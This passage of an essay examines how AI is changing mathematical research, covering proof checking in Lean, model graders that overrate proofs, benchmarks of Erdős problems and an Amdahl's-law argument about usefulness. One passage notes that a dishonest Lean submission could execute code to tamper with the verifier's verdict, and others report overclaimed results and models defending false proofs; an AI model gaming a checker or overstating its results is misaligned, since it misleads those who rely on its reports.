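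Mathematicians knew why the Jacobian conjecture was interesting long before they knew it was false, and their reasons would have been just as good if it had been true. A standard theorem of calculus says that a map with a nonzero Jacobian determinant has an inverse near each point, and the conjecture asked when these local inverses fit together into a single inverse for the whole space. It was also connected to other problems. For example, mathematicians had proved that it follows from Dixmier's conjecture, about algebras of differential operators, so the counterexample also refutes Dixmier's conjecture in three or more variables.

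In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction. Disproof removes a false belief but doesn't show where to look next. Collas adds that people soon began asking what the counterexample revealed about the original statement. The comparison slightly understates the importance of this counterexample, given what it implies for Dixmier's conjecture. But someone still has to decide what to ask next, for example whether to concentrate on the two-dimensional case or look for an extra condition that would make the statement true in every dimension.

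Machine-made conjectures can be scored automatically by comparing them with theorems people have already proved. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), a language model identifies a paper's main theorems and prepares a version of the paper with a given theorem removed. A model then generates conjectures without seeing that theorem, which serves as the target. This is a sensible test of whether a model can anticipate what mathematicians will find worth proving, but a better conjecture that the paper's authors missed wouldn't match the target. The rest of the paper may also reveal a lot about the missing theorem, since its authors probably chose their definitions with that theorem in mind.

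Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, expect such judgements to become more important. They argue that when every proof took painstaking work, mathematicians concentrated on problems their community found interesting, and most never had to explain what "interesting" meant. If machines can produce correct new results in bulk, somebody has to decide more deliberately which ones deserve attention.

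### Theorems or understanding

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known argument that theorems are not the main product of mathematics. His essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) replied to a proposal to separate speculation from proof. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, instead of how they prove theorems. In a passage that Collas quotes, he compares measuring progress by theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

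Thurston's main evidence was his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought that good problems remained, but that his results had discouraged people who might have wanted to prove something themselves, and that his papers had given outsiders little of the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and many others joined in. This is one person's interpretation of two episodes, but if it is right, a list of checked theorems would have made the study of foliations look healthy just as people were abandoning it.

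Collas calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematical work. He thinks the product is understanding, which includes choosing definitions and judging what is worth pursuing. He still values theorems because mathematicians use them to pass understanding on, but each reader has to rebuild that understanding through reading, seminars and refereeing. In August 2026 he wrote that no AI system yet chose which definitions were worth making, though he wouldn't bet against it happening.

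Part of this position is true by definition, because Collas stipulates that "understanding" means human understanding, which a machine can't produce without a reader, however good its definitions are. His more substantial argument is that a model trained to rank definitions would learn from some existing measure of quality, whereas a good definition is one that people can build on later, which nobody can observe at the time of ranking. Compactness supports this, since nobody in 1906 could have ranked its possible definitions by whether they gave Tychonoff's theorem. But human judges had the same problem, so the argument shows that early scores are unreliable whoever gives them. It leaves open whether a machine's guesses would be worse than a person's.

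Mathematicians often give definitions little credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes an unwritten code in which definitions bring no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, admits that he may appear to be exaggerating. He cites the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Klowden and Tao mention a milder version, taken from another mathematician, in which professionals have to build credibility by proving hard results before they can risk it on conjectures or philosophy.

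Timothy Gowers had the opposite complaint in *The two cultures of mathematics* (2000). He divided mathematicians into those who solve problems mainly to understand mathematics better and those who want to understand mathematics mainly to solve problems. Most would agree with both aims but differ in emphasis. He argued that subjects that appeal to theory-builders were more fashionable than problem-solving subjects such as his own, combinatorics. Bessis and Gowers may both be right, because a department can prefer fields with grand theories and still choose between candidates in them by their theorems.

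Gowers also argued that combinatorics has more theory than outsiders notice, because much of that theory consists of general principles rather than definitions or formal theorems. One such principle is that if the best examples of something seem to be evenly spread out, a random choice will often do well. Gluskin's pairs of distant spaces come from this kind of thinking. The principle is too vague to prove, and a count of definitions or theorems would not include it, even though people have used it to solve many problems.

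Klowden and Tao call this kind of material a "penumbra" around the proof. It includes the reasons for pursuing a result, the evidence that suggested it, why the argument works, and whether it might work elsewhere. People tend to include some of it when they write proofs, but a model trained only for formal correctness could produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which are valid but give readers very little insight. They consider the penumbra harder to verify automatically than formal correctness, and so less suited to reinforcement learning. Models also have less of it to learn from, because failed attempts rarely appear in print.

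### Solved problems as evidence for a theory

Gowers's problem-solvers can reply that if the point of a theory is to solve problems, then solved problems are evidence that the theory is good. A machine may be able to check the solutions, so nobody would need to score a definition directly. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who says that he cares most about definitions but that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. Scholze says one has to find the problems that need a new concept.

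Compactness supports the reply. Recall the problem of colouring the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. In 1951 Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős published a theorem which implies that if four colours are enough for every finite set of points, they are enough for the whole plane. It has a short proof from Tychonoff's theorem:

1. The set of all ways to assign one of four colours to each point of the plane is a product of four-point spaces, one for each point, so it is compact.
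2. For each finite set of points, consider the colourings of the plane that have no conflict within that set. By assumption there are some.
3. Any finite number of these conditions can hold together, because combining finitely many finite sets gives another finite set.
4. In a compact space, conditions of this kind that can hold together in finite numbers can all hold at once. (This is the covering definition, restated in terms of the complements of the open sets.) So some colouring has no conflicts anywhere.

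Fréchet's definition would justify the last step only for a countable list of conditions, but the plane has uncountably many finite sets of points. So the choice of definition matters to a concrete problem. The theorem also implies that if the plane needs at least five colours, some finite set of points does too. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found such a set with 1,581 points. A computer can check that it needs at least five colours, which rules out four as the answer for the plane.

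But the evidence is indirect. De Bruijn and Erdős's theorem came decades after the covering definition, and de Grey's points came 67 years after that. Checking those points doesn't use compactness. The theorem only guarantees that if four colours aren't enough, a finite search can in principle succeed, and it can be proved without mentioning topology. A program that rewarded de Grey's solution would have had no basis for also crediting Alexandrov and Urysohn.

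In Bessis's own work, the evidence came much sooner. His paper on Garside categories, a part of algebra related to braids, introduced a framework he considers more innovative than any theorem in the paper. The main theorem was straightforward to state and prove once he had the right definitions. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to settle a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, and that made his reputation. He jokes that the David Bessis who solved the conjecture is a "social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions. The solution is good evidence that the definition was useful, but the evidence for how much each part of the work contributed is weaker because it comes from Bessis's own account.

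Bessis accepts that solving a famous conjecture used to be reliable evidence of a new idea, because the same people built the concepts and proved the theorems. He thinks AI has broken this connection. He quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who compared human and machine solutions to ten research problems in early 2026. The human authors often developed useful new objects and terminology as they went, while the models usually "just plow ahead". If this is still true of newer models, solving a problem is weaker evidence of a new idea when a machine does it.

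Training that rewards correct final answers can reward a new concept only within a single attempt. If a model invents a useful concept halfway through a solution and then reaches the right answer, the reward makes the whole attempt more likely, including the concept. If the model instead makes an arithmetic mistake and gets the wrong answer, the reward is zero, even if the concept would have helped with a hundred other problems.

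## What formal proof checking and proof grading add

The estimates so far assume a checker that can only compare answers, and the share can be very different with another kind of checker. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has no final answer. In Lean it becomes the statement that for every whole number n there is a prime p ≥ n. The usual proof takes any prime factor p of n! + 1. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!, so dividing n! + 1 by p would leave a remainder of 1, which is impossible because p is a factor of n! + 1. Lean can check every step of this proof without a stored answer.

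In principle the same goes for nearly every theorem that has a proof, so replacing the answer checker with a proof assistant would raise the share of research theorems a machine can check from 2–8% to almost 100%. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists some large results that people have already formalized, including the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, and notes that these projects took substantial expert effort. Before Lean can check anything, somebody has to supply a definition of every term, a formal statement that means the same as the original theorem, and a formal proof.

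### Definitions, statements and proofs

Mathlib already defines prime numbers, so stating Euclid's theorem takes no new definitions. If the library lacks a term, authors can define it next to their theorem. OpenAI released Lean proofs of the results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026). In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) counted 218 definitions that OpenAI had written specially to state these theorems. A result on Ramsey numbers needed only 3, while one on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, needed 40, including definitions of an idealized computer and of the complexity class NP. Many people use Mathlib's definitions and would probably notice a mistake in one, but a definition written for a single theorem may have been read only by its author.

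It is harder to guarantee that the statement is faithful, because nothing in Lean records what the author meant. The unsolved conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 shows how small a slip can be:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The upper line states the conjecture that for every N, there is a number p such that p is greater than N, and p and p + 2 are prime. The lower line replaces the first "and" with an arrow meaning "if … then", so it claims only that for every N there is a number p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. Choosing p = 0 proves this, because zero is never greater than a whole number N ≥ 0, and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Lean would accept the proof, and the author could name the theorem `twin_prime_conjecture`.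 MathArena puts the original statement back into each submission, but that wouldn't help here because the original is wrong.

A one-line proof of a famous conjecture would make people suspicious, but some mismatches are much harder to notice. In part of Erdős problem 741, the answer depends on how somebody translates the word "density", which means the proportion of whole numbers that belong to a set. This proportion may not approach a single value as one counts further, so mathematicians distinguish between exact, upper and lower density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open.

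A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one can also be harmless. Kepler's conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18, or about 74%, of space. Kallel and El Louadi describe a mismatch in Flyspeck, the project that formalized its proof. Within a ball of radius r, the bound on the density is π/√18 + c/r. The intended statement has one constant c for all packings, but the project's version allows a different c for each. Since c/r shrinks to zero as r grows in either case, the weaker version still implies that no packing has a density above π/√18 in the limit. Somebody had to work this out by reading the statement, because the software only checks that the proof establishes it.

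Writing the formal proof can take the most work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The proof took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, or about 67,000 lines a page. Most of the extra length came from a deep result that the prose proof could cite but that nobody had yet formalized. Later proofs that rely on the same result could reuse that work, so the ratio should fall as the library of formalized results grows.

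Once all this exists, the check is very reliable. A small program called the kernel verifies the proof, so faults in the tools that helped write it don't matter. For FrontierMath Erdős, the collection of open problems stated in Lean, Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to recheck every submission from scratch. Comparator runs in isolation because a Lean file can execute other code while Lean processes it, which a dishonest submission could otherwise use to tamper with the verdict. Epoch AI says Lean surely has bugs, but expects it to accept a false proof exceedingly rarely.

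### How far Lean reaches in practice

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much current research can be stated using Mathlib's definitions. Commelin's impression that the library is at most 10% complete was about definitions, so it can't be converted directly into a share of theorems. Stating a theorem about whole numbers may require only definitions that Mathlib has had for years, even if the proof uses advanced geometry.

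Almost any theorem has a formal statement in principle, but MathArena has collected fewer usable Lean problems than final-answer questions from recent papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how MathArena builds ArXivLean, its set of Lean problems. A language model searches abstracts for theorems that seem expressible with Mathlib's existing definitions. A second model translates them into Lean, with instructions to drop any that would require substantial new definitions. Two models must then agree that the translation is faithful, and a person reviews the ones that are left. This gave 41 problems for March and April 2026, or about 20 a month, compared with about 30 final-answer questions a month from the same kind of source. The difference may be due more to cost than to Mathlib, since ArXivLean is much more expensive to build and the team may not have tried to get as many problems as possible.

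Open problems posed by Erdős look far easier to state in Lean. Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 already had Lean statements in a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom, a mathematician who has catalogued Erdős's problems, reviewed them. But Erdős mostly asked about whole numbers, graphs and points in the plane, and such questions need few definitions. Epoch AI warns against treating the 68 as a sample of all mathematics.

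Even when a problem has a Lean statement, some useful answers to it don't count. FrontierMath Erdős accepts only a proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so it would give no credit for showing that the conjecture implies a famous unsolved one. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians would often accept such a result as the final answer for now.

Language models could prove only a few of the problems in ArXivLean in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each scored 17.1%, equivalent to seven of the 41 problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 14.6%, equivalent to six. The models could run Lean, search its library and save lemmas for later use, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. GPT-5.5 scored much higher, 74%, on MathArena's final-answer research questions. That gap doesn't measure how much better it was at finding answers than proofs, because a model may have a sound argument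 and still fail to write it in Lean, where a single ArXivLean problem can require thousands of lines of code.

The same applies to FrontierMath Erdős, whose problems are also much harder. Bloom chose its 68 problems from 652 open ones, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

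Astra did better with more attempts and money. It solved five of the problems when less systematic runs with larger budgets are included, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in only one of three, so a single attempt per problem can easily miss problems that a model can solve.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. That count isn't comparable with Astra's score of 2, because it includes results from other groups that worked without the fixed budget. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions a numerator without a denominator, since companies seldom say how many problems they tried.

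Progress has also been quick on theorems whose proofs are already known. The developers of Lean run a leaderboard called lean-eval for hard formalization problems. Most of the problems aren't open, and it should be possible to state them mainly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. ByteDance's Seed Prover at one point led with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Math's Axiom Prover later led with 264. The developers add problems from time to time, which may explain some of the increase, and participants choose how much to spend. Still, the increase suggests that the labour of formalization is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for subjects Mathlib already covers.

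### Graders for proofs in prose

Most mathematicians write in prose, and a proof grader can assess their work without a formal library or a translation into a formal language. In principle, it could immediately cover the same theorems as a proof assistant. But its verdicts can be wrong, and it tends to err by giving proofs too much credit.

MathArena tested this with its jury of three models on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Before grading, a language model rewrote every solution in a standard format, so that the style of writing would have less influence. The judges could run code to check calculations. If their scores differed by more than a point or two on the seven-point scale, each model saw all three assessments and graded again. The lowest score counted. The table compares the jury and its individual members with the scores after human review:

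| Graded by | Claude Opus 4.6's solutions | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's solutions | GPT-5.4's solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review | 47.0% | 74.4% | 95.2% |
| Jury | 46.4% | 73.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 47.0% | 74.4% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 58.9% | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone | 66.1% | 85.7% | 95.2% |

MathArena normally runs each model four times, which would make 168 points available for the six problems. On that scale, the jury's total was never more than one point away from the human total. Gemini gave Claude's solutions 32 points too many.

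The judges all agreed on GPT-5.4's solutions, nearly all of which were correct. They differed on the weaker solutions, where a grader has to find the mistakes. Favouritism can't be the main reason they differed, since Gemini overrated Claude's work by more than its own. GPT-5.4 judging alone did about as well as the jury, so the table doesn't show that three judges are better than the best one. But taking the lowest of the three scores gives some protection to a team that doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

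The human scores weren't fully independent of the jury. Reviewers could read the jury's explanations, and for the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, they assumed the jury had found every relevant error and focused on whether it had marked similar errors consistently. If all three models missed a mistake in those solutions, the reviewers probably missed it too.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 272 proof problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory, at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five language models wrote solutions, and 48 people with doctoral-level training graded them on a scale from 0 to 1. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven language models then graded the same proofs, using marking guides that the experts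 had revised.

At least four of the seven judges were too generous. The figures are the largest average overratings that Gonzalez and colleagues report for each:

- **Claude Opus 4.5:** 0.18
- **DeepSeek-V3:** 0.20
- **Qwen 2.5 Max:** 0.30
- **Llama 4 Maverick:** 0.36

Gonzalez and colleagues count a score of 0.9 or more as a pass, meaning a complete proof with at most minor gaps in the writing. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of the proofs they failed (22.5 of the remaining 32.3 percentage points). An overall agreement rate could hide this, because a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts on every proof they passed.

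QEDBench's judges are older than MathArena's, and the two tests differ in how proofs are graded as well as in difficulty. An olympiad problem comes with reference solutions and a detailed scheme for awarding points, and MathArena's team spent a lot of time correcting its marking guides. A course proof may take for granted facts that one grader considers standard and another wants to see proved. We therefore can't conclude from QEDBench that model graders in late 2026 accept most bad proofs, or assume that MathArena's accuracy carries over to advanced courses or research.

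Graders may have particular trouble when the theorem itself is false. In one experiment, MathArena had models try to prove statements from BrokenArXiv, its collection of false statements, then criticize and revise their proofs up to twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview avoided claiming a false proof in 13.8% of cases before the revisions and 34.8% afterwards, while GLM 5.1 went only from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models usually tried to repair the proof instead of rejecting the statement. They were reviewing their own work, which may be harder than reviewing someone else's, but a referee also has to consider whether the theorem is false as well as whether the proof has a gap.

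Human graders are still the standard for judging other graders, but they are slow. Grading about 1,300 proofs for QEDBench took over 1,000 hours. In the second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from its contributors' own research, 30 referees examined 39 submissions, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Two or three referees read each submission without knowing who had written it. They could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, and they also judged novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations. This work has to be repeated for each new system.

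### What a correct proof leaves undecided

Checking a proof in Lean shows whether it is correct, but not whether it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Formally checking all ten proofs would not have revealed that the solutions were already published.

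Novelty can be hard to judge even when a problem really was open. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, one that everybody had missed. It can also be unclear whether two proofs are different. After a first look, they thought that Astra's six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, but they consider the question subjective. Solved problems also vary greatly in importance. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved before this collection were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques.

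A correct proof may also be hard to understand or learn from. Erdős's problem 1, from 1931, asks about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no. Its proof doesn't show how large n has to be before the largest member can fall below a given fraction of 2ⁿ, although Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably show this. Bloom found the argument more natural after he recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski regard their summaries of Astra's proofs as placeholders until experts write full papers.

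Kallel and El Louadi argue that such work will become the bottleneck. Software can check whether a proof is valid, but they think it can't settle whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended or whether the result matters. Before proof assistants, a referee who followed a proof line by line would usually notice if the statement made no sense. Automatic checking removes the need for that reading, so somebody has to examine the statement separately.

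They compare two OpenAI announcements. On the day in May 2026 that the company announced the unit distance result, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves, and other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks. The ten results announced in August came with Lean proofs, but four weeks later people were still arguing about one of them, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture is that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. A critic claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. An OpenAI mathematician disagreed, and others found an apparent error in the critique, which looked machine-written.

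OpenAI's proof files come to 20.6 megabytes, but the files that contain only the statements and their definitions are 379 times smaller, so the length of the proofs wasn't the obstacle. The statement for Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, and reading it properly takes somebody who knows both operator algebras and Lean. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", which means an AI system did the recorded review.

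The dispute about Connes's conjecture is a weaker example than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. By their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If that is right and Lean accepted the proof, Lean has checked that the groups have the property, so the critic's objection could hold only if the software were faulty. A specialist would do better to examine the other definitions. For example, Lean sorts objects into levels by size, and the file's definition of another required property considers only spaces at the same level as the group, so somebody has to decide whether this restriction matters.

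Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no tool could ever check whether a formal statement is faithful, because a program could compare it only with another formal version of the question, which somebody would then have to check too. This shows that the process must end in a judgement that isn't itself a formal proof, but not that a person has to make that judgement every time. A language model could compare the prose with the Lean code, as the two models do for ArXivLean, and people could measure how often it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues similarly say that an existing model that scores such translations may reduce the work of review but can't establish that the two versions mean the same.

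The comparison between May and August covers only two announcements from one company, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge. Experts also sometimes respond quickly. SiliconANGLE reported the day after the August release that Bloom had called the results "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance counterexample, though he was judging their importance rather than auditing the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, so that fewer new ones need auditing. They also want journals to name the person who compared each formal statement with the original question.

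## The argument from a small share to little usefulness

Final answers are rare in research, yet AI developers rely on them heavily in training. It is a short step from there to the conclusion that models trained this way can't be much use to a working mathematician. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Little mathematical work has a final answer that a program can check.
2. Answer training improves a model mainly on work of that kind.
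3. A model helps a mathematician only so far as it can do the rest of the work.

Therefore answer-trained models will be of little use to working mathematicians.

If any of the premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows, though it could still be true for other reasons.

### Critics of final answers

No prominent critic of final-answer questions seems to have made the whole argument in this form. Kevin Buzzard came close in December 2024, after OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath. In *Can AI do maths yet?* (Buzzard, 2024), a post on his Xena blog, he wrote that even a machine that was superhuman at finding numbers would have "limited applicability" in many areas of research, where the main question is usually how to prove a theorem. He credited the point to the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds, who had said that producing numerical answers isn't quite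 the same as finding original proofs.

In a follow-up post in early 2025, Buzzard argued that questions with whole-number answers don't represent the work of mathematicians, who look for patterns, make conjectures, and then prove them or find counterexamples. He also said that requiring such answers excludes many areas of mathematics. In *Proof or Bluff* (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, he added that making an educated guess at a number is far easier than deriving it rigorously. He compared writing a FrontierMath problem to inventing a compression algorithm, because a single number has to stand for a long chain of correct reasoning.

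He had also told the magazine *Science* that a system able to ace FrontierMath would mean "game over for mathematicians". This fits with his other remarks only if acing the problems takes the kind of reasoning that proofs need. He later decided that models could often get by with guesses. His objection therefore depends on how much a right answer reveals about the reasoning behind it. Premise 2 does too, because rewarding right answers also rewards good reasoning if the answers are hard to reach any other way.

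One of Buzzard's examples partly weakens his argument. He asked four models for the dimension of a space of modular forms of weight 3¹⁰⁰. Modular forms are highly symmetric functions used in number theory. The dimension is zero if the weight is odd and is given by a complicated formula if the weight is even. Since 3¹⁰⁰ is odd, the answer is zero, but all four models applied the formula and gave a huge number. Buzzard took this as a sign that models lose track of their assumptions, which would ruin a proof. But the question has a final answer, so an answer checker would have marked all four models wrong. Training on many questions with similar traps would discourage the habit he criticized.

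Buzzard also tried to collect hard number theory questions with numerical answers. Colleagues sent him 15 promising ones within a few days, then only one more before the deadline. Some had many right answers because any object with a certain property would do. This suggests that good questions of this kind are scarce even in a field that suits them, although he was asking busy people to work for free when Epoch AI was offering $7,500 per problem.

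He never concluded that the models were useless. In the follow-up post he wrote that asking a model 20 questions might produce one useful remark, and that even this was exciting.

Frieder and colleagues come closer to premise 2. They argue that collecting many competition problems and checking only the final answers is not enough to ensure that models become usable assistants for mathematicians. This is weaker than claiming that such training can't work. They also object to collections that pair theorems with finished proofs, because these leave out how anyone found the proofs. They want data on the intermediate stages of research, as well as George Pólya's "motivated proofs", in which the author explains where each step comes from.

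The earlier proof that x² + y² is at most 10/3 when 4x² − 5xy + 4y² = 5 is not motivated. It starts by subtracting 3/2 times x² + y² from both sides, with no reason given for choosing 3/2. A motivated version would include the aim, which is to subtract the largest multiple of x² + y² from 4x² − 5xy + 4y² that leaves something never negative. That multiple is 3/2, and it leaves (5/2)(x − y)².

Zhang and colleagues used final-answer questions to reach the opposite conclusion about usefulness. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, correctly answered 49% of their questions, which came from mathematics papers. They argued that these questions are closer to a mathematician's real tasks than problems designed to be as hard as possible, and took the score as evidence that models "may already serve as valuable assistants".

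The score alone doesn't establish that the models are useful. A mathematician who asks for an unknown formula has no stored answer to compare it with, and if half the replies are wrong, each reply is only a conjecture. A conjecture is still useful if it is easy to test. Someone given the triangle formula for Peisert graphs could count the triangles for q = 9 and q = 49 before trying to prove it. But o3 was right on 97.5% of the questions that Zhang and colleagues classed as easy and only 27.9% of the hard ones, and mathematicians presumably need more help with hard questions. Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, reports that Daniel Litt found o3 and similar models "genuinely useful for some math research tasks", but Litt was judging from his own experiments, not from test scores.

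### Hours instead of theorems

If "work" means theorems, premise 1 is true, since perhaps 2 to 8% of research theorems have a final answer. If it means a mathematician's time, the premise may be false, because a theorem without a final answer may depend on smaller questions that have one. For example, the proof that x² + y² is at most 10/3 takes one line once the 3/2 is found, and finding the 3/2 is a question with a final answer.

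Gowers makes the related point that nearly all mathematical research involves searching for suitable objects, whatever the main result looks like. A proof by induction, for instance, may require finding a stronger statement that is easier to prove. Suppose the theorem is that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n. Induction doesn't work directly, because a sum below 2 might not stay below 2 after the next term is added. It does work for the stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n. The next term is 1/(n + 1)², which is smaller than 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so the claim also holds for n + 1.

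An algebra program can check that 2 − 1/n is a good choice. In research, mathematicians are often looking for a property that follows from a theorem's hypothesis and implies its conclusion. Confirming that a proposed property does this means proving both implications. So Gowers's point doesn't imply that an answer checker could mark most of what mathematicians look for.

Mathematicians also spend time calculating before they have a theorem to prove, and a count of theorems leaves out this work. Pixton (2025), in *llms in math*, writes that he loves working out concrete examples when thinking about mathematics. He does this by hand if he can, and otherwise writes short programs, for example to evaluate sums over combinatorial data.

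Nobody seems to have measured how many hours such calculations take. Buzzard, following Borcherds, says researchers spend most of their time trying to come up with proofs or ideas rather than numbers. In the invented paper from earlier, working out the formula took 10 of the 400 hours, or 2.5%. But suppose a fifth of the 200 hours spent on proofs and a third of the 150 hours spent on false starts and definitions also went into calculations. That adds 90 hours and brings the share to 25%. Either figure could be right for some mathematicians.

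The share of value can also be different. Suppose a mathematician plans to spend 200 hours trying to prove a lemma that has a one in five chance of being false, and that five hours of calculation would show if it were false. If she would otherwise have spent all 200 hours without noticing, the calculation saves her 40 hours on average, eight times as long as it takes.

### How much faster the work could go

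The strength of premise 3 is easiest to judge with a formula known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose a model affects a fraction f of a mathematician's working time and makes that part s times as fast. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Fraction of time affected (f) | Speed-up if s = 2 | Speed-up if s = 10 | Upper limit |
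| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

If f is 0.03, a model that did its part instantly and perfectly would save 48 hours in a working year of 1,600 hours. Most people would call that little use. If f is 0.3, the same model would save 480 hours, and a paper that used to take a year would take less than eight and a half months. The argument therefore needs f to be close to 0.03. The share of theorems with a final answer is close to that number, but f is a share of time and may be different.

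There is also no reason for f to include only work with final answers. Pixton found models most useful where he could easily verify their output, for example by compiling a LaTeX document or running code on test cases. In *Accelerating mathematics* (2026), Buzzard lists brainstorming, literature search and intermediate questions that come up on the way to harder problems. Models learn from a lot of text and code before answer training begins, so they could be good at some of these tasks even if answer training contributed nothing. Anyone who concludes that answer-trained models are of little use must also assume that they have few other useful skills.

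However, the formula leaves out the time people spend checking a model's output. Buzzard describes a model that gave yes as the answer to a question, with a worthless proof. When he pointed out a problem, it changed its answer to no and produced a "proof" of that instead. If checking adds a fraction c of the original working time, the speed-up becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s + c). With f = 0.3, s = 10 and c = 0.1, this is 1.20 instead of 1.37. With f = 0.03 and s = 10, a c of only 0.03 makes the mathematician slightly slower than before.

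The formula also leaves out what people can learn from doing calculations by hand. Someone may learn more from working through an example than from its result, and so could take longer on the proof if a model supplied the result.

### Work that used to cost too much

The formula applies to a fixed list of tasks. A task that nobody attempted because it would have taken too long contributes nothing to f, so the formula omits the benefit of a model that makes the task quick enough to attempt.

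Suppose our mathematician with f = 0.03 wants to test 20 conjectures. Each search for a counterexample takes 100 hours and has a 5% chance of success. Testing all 20 would take 2,000 hours, more than a working year, and would produce one counterexample on average, so she doesn't try. Now suppose a model reduces each search to one hour of her time. She can test all 20 conjectures in 20 hours, less than half of the 48 hours that the model has saved her elsewhere. Her speed-up under the formula is still at most 1.03, although she can now expect to find a counterexample that she wouldn't have looked for without the model.

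Real searches may already be cheap enough for this to matter. OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems it announced in August 2026, none of which had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it solved one problem in ten, each solution cost up to $20,000, and if it solved one in a hundred, up to $200,000. The price doesn't show how the model acquired its skill, so it isn't evidence for or against premise 2.

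Gowers suspects that much of the models' success comes from their speed, which lets them try many ideas, not necessarily very original ones, until one works. A person has to give up on unpromising ideas much sooner.

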